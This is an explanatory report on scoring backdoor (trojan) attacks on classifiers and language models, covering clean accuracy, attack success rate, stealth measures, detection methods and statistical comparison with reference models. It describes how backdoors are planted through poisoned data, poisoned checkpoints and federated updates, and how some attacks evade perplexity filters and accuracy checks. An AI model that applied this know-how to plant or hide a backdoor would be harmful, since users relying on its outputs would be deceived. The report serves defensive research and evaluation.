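# Scoring backdoor attacks: clean accuracy, attack success rate, and what a good clean score does not prove

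## What a backdoor is and the two scores used to judge it

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model, during training or by editing its weights, and that appears only when an input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on an object in a photograph, a phrase in a text, a writing style or a topic. The model does what the attacker chose when the trigger is present, and otherwise does the job its user wants. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would see the odd behaviour and become suspicious.

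Researchers judge a backdoor attack by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The attacker needs both to be high, so neither number is enough to judge the attack by itself.

### Classifiers and test sets

Most of this research began with classifiers. A classifier predicts which of a fixed set of categories, or classes, an input belongs to. For example, it might predict which digit or road sign an image shows, or whether an email is spam. A neural-network classifier computes a score for each class from the input and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which can number in the millions. Training adjusts those weights, over many examples with known labels, until the outputs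 mostly match the labels.

A network can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and measure how often the finished model labels them correctly. A score of 94% on 10,000 test images means 9,400 right answers. The score is a fair forecast of how the model will do on new inputs, provided that they resemble the test set. Attackers exploit this condition when they plant a backdoor. If no test image carries the trigger, the score does not measure how the model responds to it, which is the behaviour the attacker cares about.

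### The parts of an attack

Suppose an attacker wants a car's road-sign classifier to label every stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made this example well known. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. Reading signs correctly is the main task, and giving the target class to signs with the sticker is the backdoor subtask. These two terms follow *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), where the attacker wants a model with high accuracy on both tasks.

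A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker altered or added to teach the backdoor. It doesn't have to look tampered with. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines an attack that leaves every training image intact and falsifies only the labels, 3% of them. Some papers also use "poisoned" for triggered inputs, which are used in testing rather than training, so a reader has to work out from context which set is meant.

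A trigger can be present in an input that nobody has modified. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, whose triggers are features of the scene itself. For example, a model might label all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds. A clean input is therefore one that lacks the trigger, so an unmodified photograph of a purple car counts as a triggered input if purple cars are the trigger.

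### How a backdoor differs from other failures

Every classifier makes unintended errors, mostly between classes that look alike. Dey and Islam point out that a model trained on correct labels will confuse dogs with cats but hardly ever trucks with deer. A backdoor produces a different kind of error, in which one feature repeatedly leads to the same wrong answer on inputs that the model would otherwise get right.

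An adversarial example is an input altered at test time so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for a small change that pushes the input across the boundary between two classes, usually by querying the model many times. A backdoor attacker changes the model before then. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe adversarial changes as exploiting the boundaries between classes and backdoors as moving them. Because the backdoor attacker already knows the trigger, using it requires no search at test time. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the aim as a single trigger that works on any input to any model trained on the poisoned data. This is the classic case, but some attacks vary the trigger from input to input and others work on only one class.

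Backdoors and adversarial attacks are not always easy to tell apart. Researchers have found "universal" adversarial changes that fool an unmodified model on many different inputs, and from outside these look much like triggers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that a backdoor with a pixel-pattern trigger is the weaker attack, because the attacker must both corrupt the training and alter the input, while an adversarial attacker only has to alter the input. They argue that this changes with semantic triggers, which are features already present in the input. Suppose an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. An adversarial attacker would have to deface hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor works in every car that runs the model with no further effort. The NIST report describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data,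 but this doesn't hold for semantic triggers, since they work on unaltered inputs.

An adversarial attack doesn't change the model, so the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same and, as *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) observes, doesn't need to be measured. A backdoor attack does change the model, so someone has to check whether it changed anything besides adding the backdoor.

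Backdoors are also easy to confuse with what the NIST report calls availability poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to lower accuracy everywhere and make the model useless. In an early example from 2008, researchers retrained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email, and it then blocked a good deal of legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues note that such damage usually shows up as a sharp drop in the standard performance figures. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Backdoor Learning* that a user can easily catch classical poisoning by testing the model on a local set of examples, but that this check is of limited use against a backdoor. They also describe poisoning that makes a model fail on a few inputs picked beforehand. It preserves accuracy elsewhere, as a backdoor does, but it has no trigger and so does not extend to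 new inputs.

### Where backdoors come in

An attacker needs some influence over the training process or the finished weights. Li and colleagues classify the opportunities for attack by how much control the user has given up. A user who trains on someone else's dataset still controls the training and can inspect the data. A user who rents a training platform also gives up control of the training run. A user who downloads a finished model can examine only the model, and a user who accesses one through a provider's interface can examine only its answers.

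Language models have widened the first of these openings because developers train them largely on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds that developers often buy the smaller datasets used in later training from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security analysis of coding agents, treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as possible routes for an attack.

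An attacker can also plant a backdoor through shared training. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones, train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which averages them. By design, the server has no access to the participants' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that one malicious participant, selected in a single round, could backdoor the joint model.

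### The two scores

In words, the formulas are:

clean accuracy = clean test inputs that the model labels correctly ÷ all clean test inputs

attack success rate = triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered inputs

To put this in symbols, let f be the model under test and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. There are N clean test inputs x with true labels y. There are M further inputs to which a function T adds the trigger, and t is the target class. Then:

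clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x) = y]

ASR = (1/M) Σ 1[f(T(x)) = t]

Clean accuracy compares the classifier's output with the true label, while attack success rate (ASR) compares it with the label the attacker wants. If the car's classifier reads a stickered stop sign as "yield", that dangerous mistake does not count towards the ASR, because the attacker wanted "speed limit". Evaluators also commonly exclude inputs that already belong to the target class from the ASR, as *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) does, because a correct answer on such an input would otherwise count as a successful attack.

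Neither score is enough on its own. A broken classifier that assigns every input to the target class has an ASR of 100%, but on a test set with ten equally common classes its clean accuracy is 10%, and no user would keep it. A working classifier with no backdoor has high clean accuracy and an ASR near zero. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, treats most attacks as successful only if the trained model scores high on both.

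Both formulas apply to the backdoored model. Li and colleagues define them that way, as does *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), which calls them the two standard metrics and uses clean accuracy to measure an attack's stealth. Papers do not always report both scores. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

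Abad and colleagues also complain, rightly, about inconsistent names. "BA" means benign accuracy in Li and colleagues' survey, but in *FLAME* (2021), a defence for federated learning, it means backdoor accuracy, which is the ASR. A defender wants benign accuracy to be high and backdoor accuracy to be low, so anyone who confuses them reads the results backwards.

| Source | Score on clean inputs | Score on triggered inputs |
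|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | benign accuracy (BA) | attack success rate (ASR) |
| *FLAME* | main task accuracy (MA) | backdoor accuracy (BA) |
| *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* | main task accuracy (MTA) | attack success rate, backdoor task accuracy |
| *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* | clean accuracy (CACC) | attack success rate (ASR) |
| Dey and Islam | clean test accuracy (CTA) | poison test accuracy (PTA) |

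### An example with four numbers

Suppose a company suspects that its image classifier has a backdoor and, unusually, knows the trigger. It trains a second classifier, the reference model, in the same way but without the poisoned examples. It then runs both models on 10,000 clean images and on a set of images containing the trigger. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Clean inputs given the correct label | Triggered inputs given the attacker's label |
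|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 94.0% | 2% |
| Suspect model | 93.8% | 97% |

Training without a backdoor achieves 94.0% accuracy on this task, which is the baseline for the score below it. The suspect model scores 93.8%, or 20 fewer correct images out of 10,000. A user who saw only that score would think the model was a good classifier.

At 97%, the backdoor works almost every time. The 2% is how often a classifier with no backdoor assigns triggered images to the attacker's class, either through ordinary confusion or because the trigger hides something the classifier relies on. It is the baseline for the 97%, just as the 94.0% is the baseline for the 93.8%.

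Most papers that report both scores give the bottom row, 93.8% and 97%. Some also give the 94.0%, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends reporting how much an attack changes clean performance. The usual definitions do not require reporting the 2%.

Dey and Islam report both scores for a model trained on correct labels and for one trained on false labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and an attack meant to make the model classify trucks as deer. The model trained on correct labels scored 92.57% on clean images and classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. The model trained on false labels scored 89.47% and 99.73%. The attack has an almost perfect ASR but lowers clean accuracy by about three points, a drop that someone could notice with a reference model but probably not without one. In their test with dogs and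 cats, the model trained on correct labels already classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

This report first covers clean accuracy and how it came to be treated as a measure of stealth, then attack success rate and how it can be corrected using a reference model. It then discusses language models that answer in free text, defences that are claimed to remove a backdoor, and the situation of most users, who have a good clean score but don't know what the trigger might be.

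## Why accuracy on clean data came to stand for stealth

In 2017, training a large image classifier could take weeks of computing, so many people paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a finished network. Gu and colleagues assumed that these customers could check a model's accuracy before using it. This assumption led backdoor researchers to measure clean accuracy.

### The acceptance test

In their setup, a user sends a trainer the training data and the design of the network, meaning the number and size of its layers. The trainer sends back the weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they keep some labelled examples to themselves, called a validation set, and accept the model only if it does well enough on them:

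accuracy of the returned model on the validation set ≥ a*

The bar, a*, may come from the user's knowledge of the task, a contract with the trainer, or the accuracy of a simpler model the user trained in-house.

The attacker is the trainer. The model they return must reach accuracy a* on examples they have never seen, and its output must differ from an honestly trained model's whenever the trigger is present. Because the user chose the design, the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and has to fit the backdoor into the weights.

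Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network labelled 99.5% of them correctly. The researchers then ran 90 attacks, one for every way of turning one digit into another, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the ordinary network's, and in some cases slightly below it. On triggered images, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time.

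In a harder version, called the all-to-all attack, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, so a triggered 3 was classified as a 4. The backdoored network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the ordinary network. The difference is only two or three images in 10,000, but a user choosing by clean accuracy would pick the backdoored network. On triggered images, which Gu and colleagues scored against the attacker's labels, the error was 0.56%, so the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time.

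The results on road signs were less clear-cut. The ordinary network averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, and three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on which sticker served as the trigger. All three classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A user who required 85% accuracy on clean images would accept all three backdoored networks, and a user who required 88% would reject only one.

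The bar therefore differs from the comparison that most papers now make between a backdoored model and a reference model. That comparison is a stricter test, but few victims could run it, because someone able to train the reference model would not have needed to hire the trainer.

### The same condition in shared training

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied the two goals to federated learning and added a third. Federated training runs in rounds, and each round uses a new random selection of participants, so an attacker who controls only one or a few of them may be selected just once.

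The attacker wants high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor subtask, and also wants the backdoor to last for several rounds after the attack. Honest participants keep training the model and may overwrite the backdoor. In the experiments, one malicious update immediately raised accuracy on the subtask to almost 100%. Subtask accuracy then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task was unaffected throughout.

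Poisoning without a trigger would probably fail the acceptance test. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the training data could cause a chosen class to be misclassified 99% of the time. That would lower the model's accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on a validation set with ten equally common classes.

### The argument and its premises

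The case for treating clean accuracy as a sign of stealth rests on three premises:

1. The victim decides whether to use a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. None of those examples contains the trigger.
3. The victim accepts any model that reaches the bar and rejects any model that doesn't.

If the first and third are true, an attacker has to keep accuracy above the bar, because otherwise the victim discards the model and the backdoor never runs. If the second is also true, the test can't detect the backdoor's own errors, only whatever damage the attack did elsewhere. The backdoor is therefore hidden well enough from this victim as long as the model's accuracy stays above the bar.

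The second premise usually holds because the attacker picks the trigger. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of every clean digit image was dark, so none of them could set off the backdoor by accident. The premise is weaker for triggers that occur naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used green cars as one trigger, and CIFAR-10 already contained 30 images of them.

The first premise describes a customer who receives a finished model, so it fits federated learning less well. A federated model keeps changing while people use it, so nobody makes a single decision to accept it. The server also cannot simply reject participants whose own models score badly, because honest participants with unusual data submit inaccurate models too, and the system is meant to learn from such data. The attacker still has to preserve the joint model's accuracy, but mainly because its users would notice a decline.

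The third premise carries most of the weight. It supposes that the victim looks at nothing except accuracy.

### Why accuracy costs the attacker so little

Keeping accuracy high is usually not a serious obstacle for the attacker, because the main task and the backdoor subtask rarely conflict on the same inputs. Suppose a share q of the user's validation examples happen to contain the trigger, and the backdoored model matches one without the backdoor on all the others. Even if it gets every triggered example wrong, its accuracy is lower by at most q. If one example in a thousand contains the trigger, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, and if none does, it doesn't fall at all.

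This assumes that one network can learn both jobs without one interfering with the other. Gu and colleagues pictured the ideal attack as two networks side by side, one classifying the image and the other looking for the trigger, with a final step that overrides the first whenever the second finds something. Their experiments showed that a single network of the user's own design could do both. In the digit networks, they found filters (small pattern detectors) dedicated to the trigger. In the road-sign network, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

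Bagdasaryan and colleagues likewise call their attack "two-task learning". The backdoor images are a tiny fraction of what all the participants train on, so they have little or no effect on the main task.

A backdoor can also lower clean accuracy. In the digit experiments, clean error rose as the share of backdoored images in the training data increased. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a model trained on too few ordinary images alongside the trigger classified most inputs as birds, the attacker's target class. Gu and colleagues also progressively strengthened a backdoor that had survived retraining on Swedish road signs. At the strongest setting, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. An attacker who had to meet a minimum clean accuracy would have used a much weaker setting.

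Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor attack incurs an unavoidable penalty on clean data, and that the penalty grows with how common the trigger is there. The penalty for a rare trigger is small for the same reason that q is small.

Recent measurements suggest that most attacks reduce clean accuracy very little. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten image attacks on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, their reference model scored 94.7%, and the backdoored versions scored between 93.4% and 95.0%. Some attacks reduced accuracy more on other data. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, cut clean accuracy from 87.7% to 79.1% in one setting on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

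### From a condition to a measure

Researchers came to treat high clean accuracy, originally a condition of the attack, as a measure of how well hidden the attack is. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, write that clean accuracy measures stealth "at the model level", since a backdoored model should behave like a benign one on clean inputs. The convention has carried over to language models. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), an effective attack keeps clean accuracy high to remain stealthy. Khilar gives a reason similar to that of Gu and colleagues, writing that an attack that wrecks clean accuracy is not useful "because the owner would notice".

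Other researchers classify clean accuracy differently. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to measure utility. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) also treats accuracy on clean inputs as utility, and assesses stealth partly by how often the backdoor's output appears when no trigger is present. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) groups clean accuracy with ASR under effectiveness. Abad and colleagues recorded stealth as a separate category in their review of defence papers.

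Clean accuracy is better described as a measure of utility than of stealth. A large drop in accuracy can reveal an attack, but the absence of a drop rules out only one way of discovering it. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers who reported only clean accuracy and ASR were ignoring stealth, and that most existing attacks on text classifiers were easy to notice by other means.

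### Someone who reads the training data

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset has to get it past people who can inspect the examples. Cui and colleagues recommend reporting two properties of such a dataset. The first is the poison rate, the share of examples that are poisoned. A higher rate generally makes the backdoor more reliable, but it also gives readers more chances to find a poisoned example and may lower clean accuracy. The second is label consistency, which is whether each poisoned example already belonged to the target class. If it did, its label looks correct and a reader has less reason to suspect the example. Attacks that use only correctly labeled examples are harder to carry out, and in Cui and colleagues' tests they were less effective than attacks that falsified labels.

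Gupta and colleagues also had people judge text poisoned by three attacks on a set of movie reviews. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training data and left all labels correct. One rewrote reviews in the style of the Bible, another forced them into an unusual sentence structure, and the third, BITE, changed individual words. Clean accuracy barely distinguished the models, at 91.3% for the one trained on clean data and 91.6%, 91.7% and 91.8% for the three with backdoors. The human ratings differed more, with the Bible style scoring 0.57, BITE 0.61 and the unusual sentence structure 0.71 on a suspicion scale where lower is better for the attacker.

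The least suspicious of the three was also the least effective, with an ASR of 17.0%, compared with 62.8% for BITE. Gupta and colleagues define stealth relative to a developer who reads some of the data, and say that BITE may not be stealthy to one who studies the distribution of words or runs a backdoor detector.

### Someone who reads the inputs

The company running a model can also screen what users send to it. Yang and colleagues measure how well this works with the detection success rate, the share of triggered inputs in which a simple filter finds the trigger. The filter uses perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts poorly. The filter deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of the remaining text. If perplexity drops sharply, the deleted word probably didn't belong there. The filter flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity,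 and it succeeds if the trigger is among them.

Yang and colleagues tested two common kinds of trigger, a rare word and a whole innocuous sentence, inserted into the text. The table gives their results in percent. The clean scores are accuracies for the three review datasets and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the two toxic-comment datasets.

| Data | Clean score, no backdoor | Clean score, rare-word trigger | Rare word detected | Clean score, sentence trigger | Sentence detected |
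|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 93.46 | 93.33 | 99.96 | 93.41 | 0.04 |
| Amazon reviews | 97.03 | 96.42 | 99.48 | 97.04 | 0.02 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.39 | 97.32 | 98.28 | 97.41 | 0.01 |
| Twitter comments | 93.89 | 93.98 | 69.60 | 93.94 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw comments | 80.79 | 80.86 | 70.36 | 81.02 | 1.16 |

No clean score changed by more than about 0.6 points, yet the filter caught nearly every rare-word trigger in the reviews and almost none of the sentence triggers. Rare-word triggers escaped the filter more often in toxic comments because those comments already contain unusual swear words, which the filter can flag instead.

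The near-zero detection rates for sentences are partly a result of the scoring rule. Yang and colleagues counted a sentence as detected only if the filter flagged more than half of its words. Tweets in their data average 17 words. If a ten-word sentence is added to a tweet of that length, the filter flags two or three of the 27 words, but it would have to flag at least six of the ten added words. The rule makes detection practically impossible on such short texts, so the zero for Twitter is weak evidence that the sentence is well hidden. The result for IMDB, where reviews are about 230 words long, is more convincing. Ordinary phrases that resemble part of the trigger sentence also often set off the backdoor, a weakness this filter doesn't test.

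Cui and colleagues score the triggered text as a whole. They measure how much the trigger raises perplexity and the number of grammar errors, and how close the text stays to the original meaning. On short movie reviews, inserting rare words raised average perplexity by 413, but the similarity score was still 93 out of 100. Adding a sentence lowered perplexity by 142, so by that measure the triggered text was more natural than the original, but similarity dropped to 84. Forcing the review into a fixed sentence structure also lowered perplexity, and similarity dropped to 66. An attack can therefore look good or bad depending on which score its designers report.

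The scores also depend on the data. Rare words raised perplexity by 1,374 on a set of tweets, some of them hateful, but by 18 on news articles, probably in part because the articles are longer, so one strange word affects the score less.

Cui and colleagues treat similarity as a check on whether the attack is valid, separate from its stealth. If inserting the trigger changes what a review says, the model may be right to change its answer.

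### Someone who inspects the model

Gu and colleagues' dedicated neurons were an early sign that a backdoor can be easy to see inside a model that passes its accuracy test. In text classifiers, Cui and colleagues found that poisoned examples formed their own clusters in the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers into which it converts each input before classifying it. Dropping the smaller clusters from the training data removed many backdoors but did nothing against BITE. Gupta and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples stand out in this way only when their labels are false. If so, correct labels help hide an attack from someone inspecting hidden states as well as from someone reading the data.

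Other detection methods examine only the weights. Khilar compares a suspect language model with the trusted model it was built from and with a few clean models built from the same source. The method looks for the word fragment to which the suspect's altered weights respond most unusually. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top candidate out of roughly 50,000 was a piece of the real trigger phrase. A user who checked only those models' accuracy would have noticed nothing unusual. Khilar tested the method only on small models and an artificial task, and an attacker who knew how it worked could evade it without losing clean accuracy.

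Tajalli and colleagues tested whether an attack hidden from one observer is also hidden from others, using 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate. They measured how much the trigger changes the image, how far triggered or poisoned images separate from clean ones in the network's hidden states, and how strongly the backdoor shows up in particular parts of the network. The table shows five of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Larger numbers in the last three columns mean there is more for an inspector to find.

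| Attack | Clean accuracy (reference model 94.7%) | ASR | Change to the image | Separation in hidden states | Strongest internal response to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 94.4% | 99.8% | 0.525 | 0.500 | 8.50 |
| Adap-Blend | 94.6% | 87.9% | 4.97 | 0.149 | 4.58 |
| Grond | 94.7% | 92.9% | 1.62 | 0.435 | 2.43 |
| DFST | 95.0% | 100% | 10.8 | 0.519 | 6.41 |
| DFBA | 94.3% | 100% | 2.99 | not defined | 413 |

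All five are within half a point of the reference model's accuracy on clean images. BppAttack barely alters the picture, since it only slightly reduces the number of colours, but its poisoned images are clearly separated from clean ones in the network's hidden states. Adap-Blend alters the picture more, but its poisoned images are harder to distinguish from clean ones in the hidden states. DFBA routes its backdoor through a single channel in each layer, and the internal response to its trigger is about 170 times that of Grond. Across all the combinations, attacks that changed the image less tended to leave slightly more evidence in the network's parameters, with an average rank correlation of −0.28. No attack left the least evidence in all three places (the image, the hidden states and the parameters).

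Many of these measurements require the trigger, the poisoned data or a reference model, which a defender often lacks but the researcher who built the attack has. The measurements indicate how much evidence exists, and a given defender will find less. Tajalli and colleagues also decline to define stealth as getting past current defences, because a defence may miss evidence that exists.

They recommend that anyone who calls an attack stealthy name the kind of observation they mean and, if the claim is broad, give at least one measurement of each kind. They also want ASR reported next to these figures, because a backdoor that the network failed to learn leaves little to find. In the hidden states of a network trained on Imagenette, the poisoned images from one version of the Adap-Patch attack were almost perfectly mixed with clean images, but the attack's ASR was 0.6%.

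## Measuring how the model behaves without the trigger

An evaluator who has a reference model can compare its clean accuracy with the attacked model's to see whether the attack has damaged performance on the main task. However, clean accuracy may be a poor measure of stealth.

### Comparing with a reference model

A careful comparison takes four steps:

1. Decide how large a drop in accuracy would matter, before seeing any results.
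2. Train several reference models and several backdoored ones in the same way, except that the reference models get the original versions of the poisoned examples. Within each group, change only the random seed, the number that settles the network's starting weights and the order of its training data.
3. Run every model on the same clean test inputs and record which ones each model gets right.
4. Report the difference in accuracy between the two groups, with an interval that gives the range of true differences compatible with the results.

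Researchers who built the attack can do all of this. Someone who downloaded a finished model usually can't, and may have to compare it with a trusted model of the same design. Any difference in accuracy could then come from other differences in their training.

Evaluators can also check the procedure by comparing two clean models with each other. If it regularly finds differences where none exist, its results on a suspect model mean little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs this kind of null test on two samples of the same model, and also uses paired comparisons and tolerances fixed in advance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, says that researchers have largely reported language-model scores without error bars.

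### How small a drop the test can detect

A different set of test images would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a model with accuracy p on N inputs:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For a clean accuracy of 94% measured on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 93.5% to 94.5%.

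If an evaluator tests two such models on separate sets of 10,000 images, both scores have sampling error. The standard error of the difference is √(0.24² + 0.24²), or about 0.34 points, so the scores must differ by about 0.66 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. In the earlier invented example, the suspect model scored 93.8% and the reference model 94.0%. With separate test sets, the 95% interval for the suspect model would run from 0.86 points worse than the reference to 0.46 points better.

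Testing both models on the same images removes much of this noise, because an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired test looks only at the images on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the reference model alone is right on b images and the suspect model alone is right on c, then:

difference = (c − b)/N

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/N

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, provides data for a realistic estimate of b + c. Jordan trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed, and the networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images. The variation between them implies that for any two networks, there would be about 420 images that one classified correctly and the other didn't. That gives a standard error of about 0.20 points, so a paired test could detect a difference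 of 0.40 points instead of 0.66. It still could not detect the 0.2-point drop in the example. With b = 220 and c = 200, the interval runs from 0.6 points worse to 0.2 points better.

Pairing helps more when the two models are closely related. Suppose the attacker made the suspect model by lightly retraining the reference model, and there are only 60 images that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't. The reference model is right on 40 of them and the suspect on 20. The drop is again 0.2 points, but the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.05 points worse, so the test has detected a real loss.

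Small test sets give much less precise scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing two models problem by problem, and averaging over repeated answers to each problem, can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores to 1 or 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that anyone comparing models publish the paired differences and their standard errors. Readers can't work these out from two overall scores.

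### Why one training run is not enough

A paired test can show that two particular models differ, but not that the poisoned examples caused the difference, because clean models trained from different seeds also differ. The accuracies of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best network scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 10,000 seeds with a shorter training run and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. The spread was similar with longer training, and Picard concluded that the seed alone could explain a half-point difference. A researcher who trains one clean model and one backdoored model could report a half-point loss or gain that the backdoor did not cause.

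Most of the variation Jordan measured came from luck with particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The networks' true accuracy on new images varied by an estimated 0.03 points. When training is this stable, the interval from a paired test is already wide enough to cover the differences between seeds.

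Results vary more between runs in some other kinds of training. Jordan also trained BERT-large, an older language model, 1,000 times to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its error rate had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, nearly all of it from real differences in quality between the trained models. Variation also increased when the test images came from a different source than the training images. In such cases, a paired test on a large test set would often detect a real difference between two clean models.

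Repeating the training with different seeds solves this but takes more compute. With five models of each kind and a seed standard deviation of 0.15 points, an evaluator could detect a difference in average accuracy as small as about 0.22 points on that test set. With BERT-large's variation, an evaluator with five of each could detect only a difference of more than three points. Picard recommends reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over seeds.

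Models trained from different seeds may have similar accuracy but differ in security. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a network's answer was provably safe from small changes to the input. Across only ten seeds, the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. That property is different from backdoor behavior, but the gap is a good reason to measure attack success and false activation, as well as clean accuracy, across several seeds.

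### Deciding how large a drop matters

Attack papers differ in how large a drop in clean accuracy they treat as harmless. *T-Backdoor* (2026), an attack on networks that process event-camera recordings, calls a loss of 1% to 3% negligible. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, call their attack highly stealthy because it lowers clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points. For a model with 94% accuracy, losing 1.5 points means 25% more mistakes, and losing 3 points means 50% more.

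Some papers set no figure for an acceptable drop in clean accuracy. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes an attack on models that classify rows of a table. It reports that clean accuracy stayed similar to that of the clean models in all its results, and leaves clean accuracy out of its comparison with other attacks for that reason. Yet on a bank-marketing dataset, one type of model scored 82.98% without the backdoor and 79.94% with it at the highest poison rate. A drop of three points may well be tolerable in that setting, but a reader can't tell whether the researchers would have thought so before they saw the result.

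Researchers also often write that an attack caused "no significant drop" in accuracy. This means only that the test did not detect a drop, which can happen because the test set is too small. If two models with about 94% accuracy are each tested on a separate set of 200 images, their scores must differ by more than 4.6 points for the difference to be significant. A measured drop of four points would therefore still count as "no significant drop".

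The stronger claim, that any drop is smaller than a stated tolerance, requires the whole interval to lie within that tolerance. In the paired example above, the interval ran from 0.6 points worse to 0.2 points better. With a tolerance of one point, the evaluator can say that the backdoor did no important damage to average accuracy. With a tolerance of half a point, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes both no drop and a drop larger than the tolerance. More test images or training runs would narrow the interval, while loosening the tolerance afterwards would only make the result look better.

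### What an average can hide

Overall accuracy averages over classes, but a backdoor may damage one class much more than the others. Per-class accuracy is the share of clean inputs from a given class that the model labels correctly. Gu and colleagues published these figures for their road-sign networks. The figures are percentages, and "speed limit" is the target class.

| Class | No backdoor | Yellow-square trigger | Bomb trigger | Flower trigger |
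|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

When the trigger was a bomb sticker, average accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 12. The network misread almost a quarter of the speed-limit signs without a sticker, twice as many as before. When the trigger was a flower, average accuracy rose slightly, while accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 points. Gu and colleagues describe the averages as comparable and don't discuss the speed-limit figures. They give no confidence intervals, so chance might explain the smaller changes, but it is a less likely explanation for the 12-point fall.

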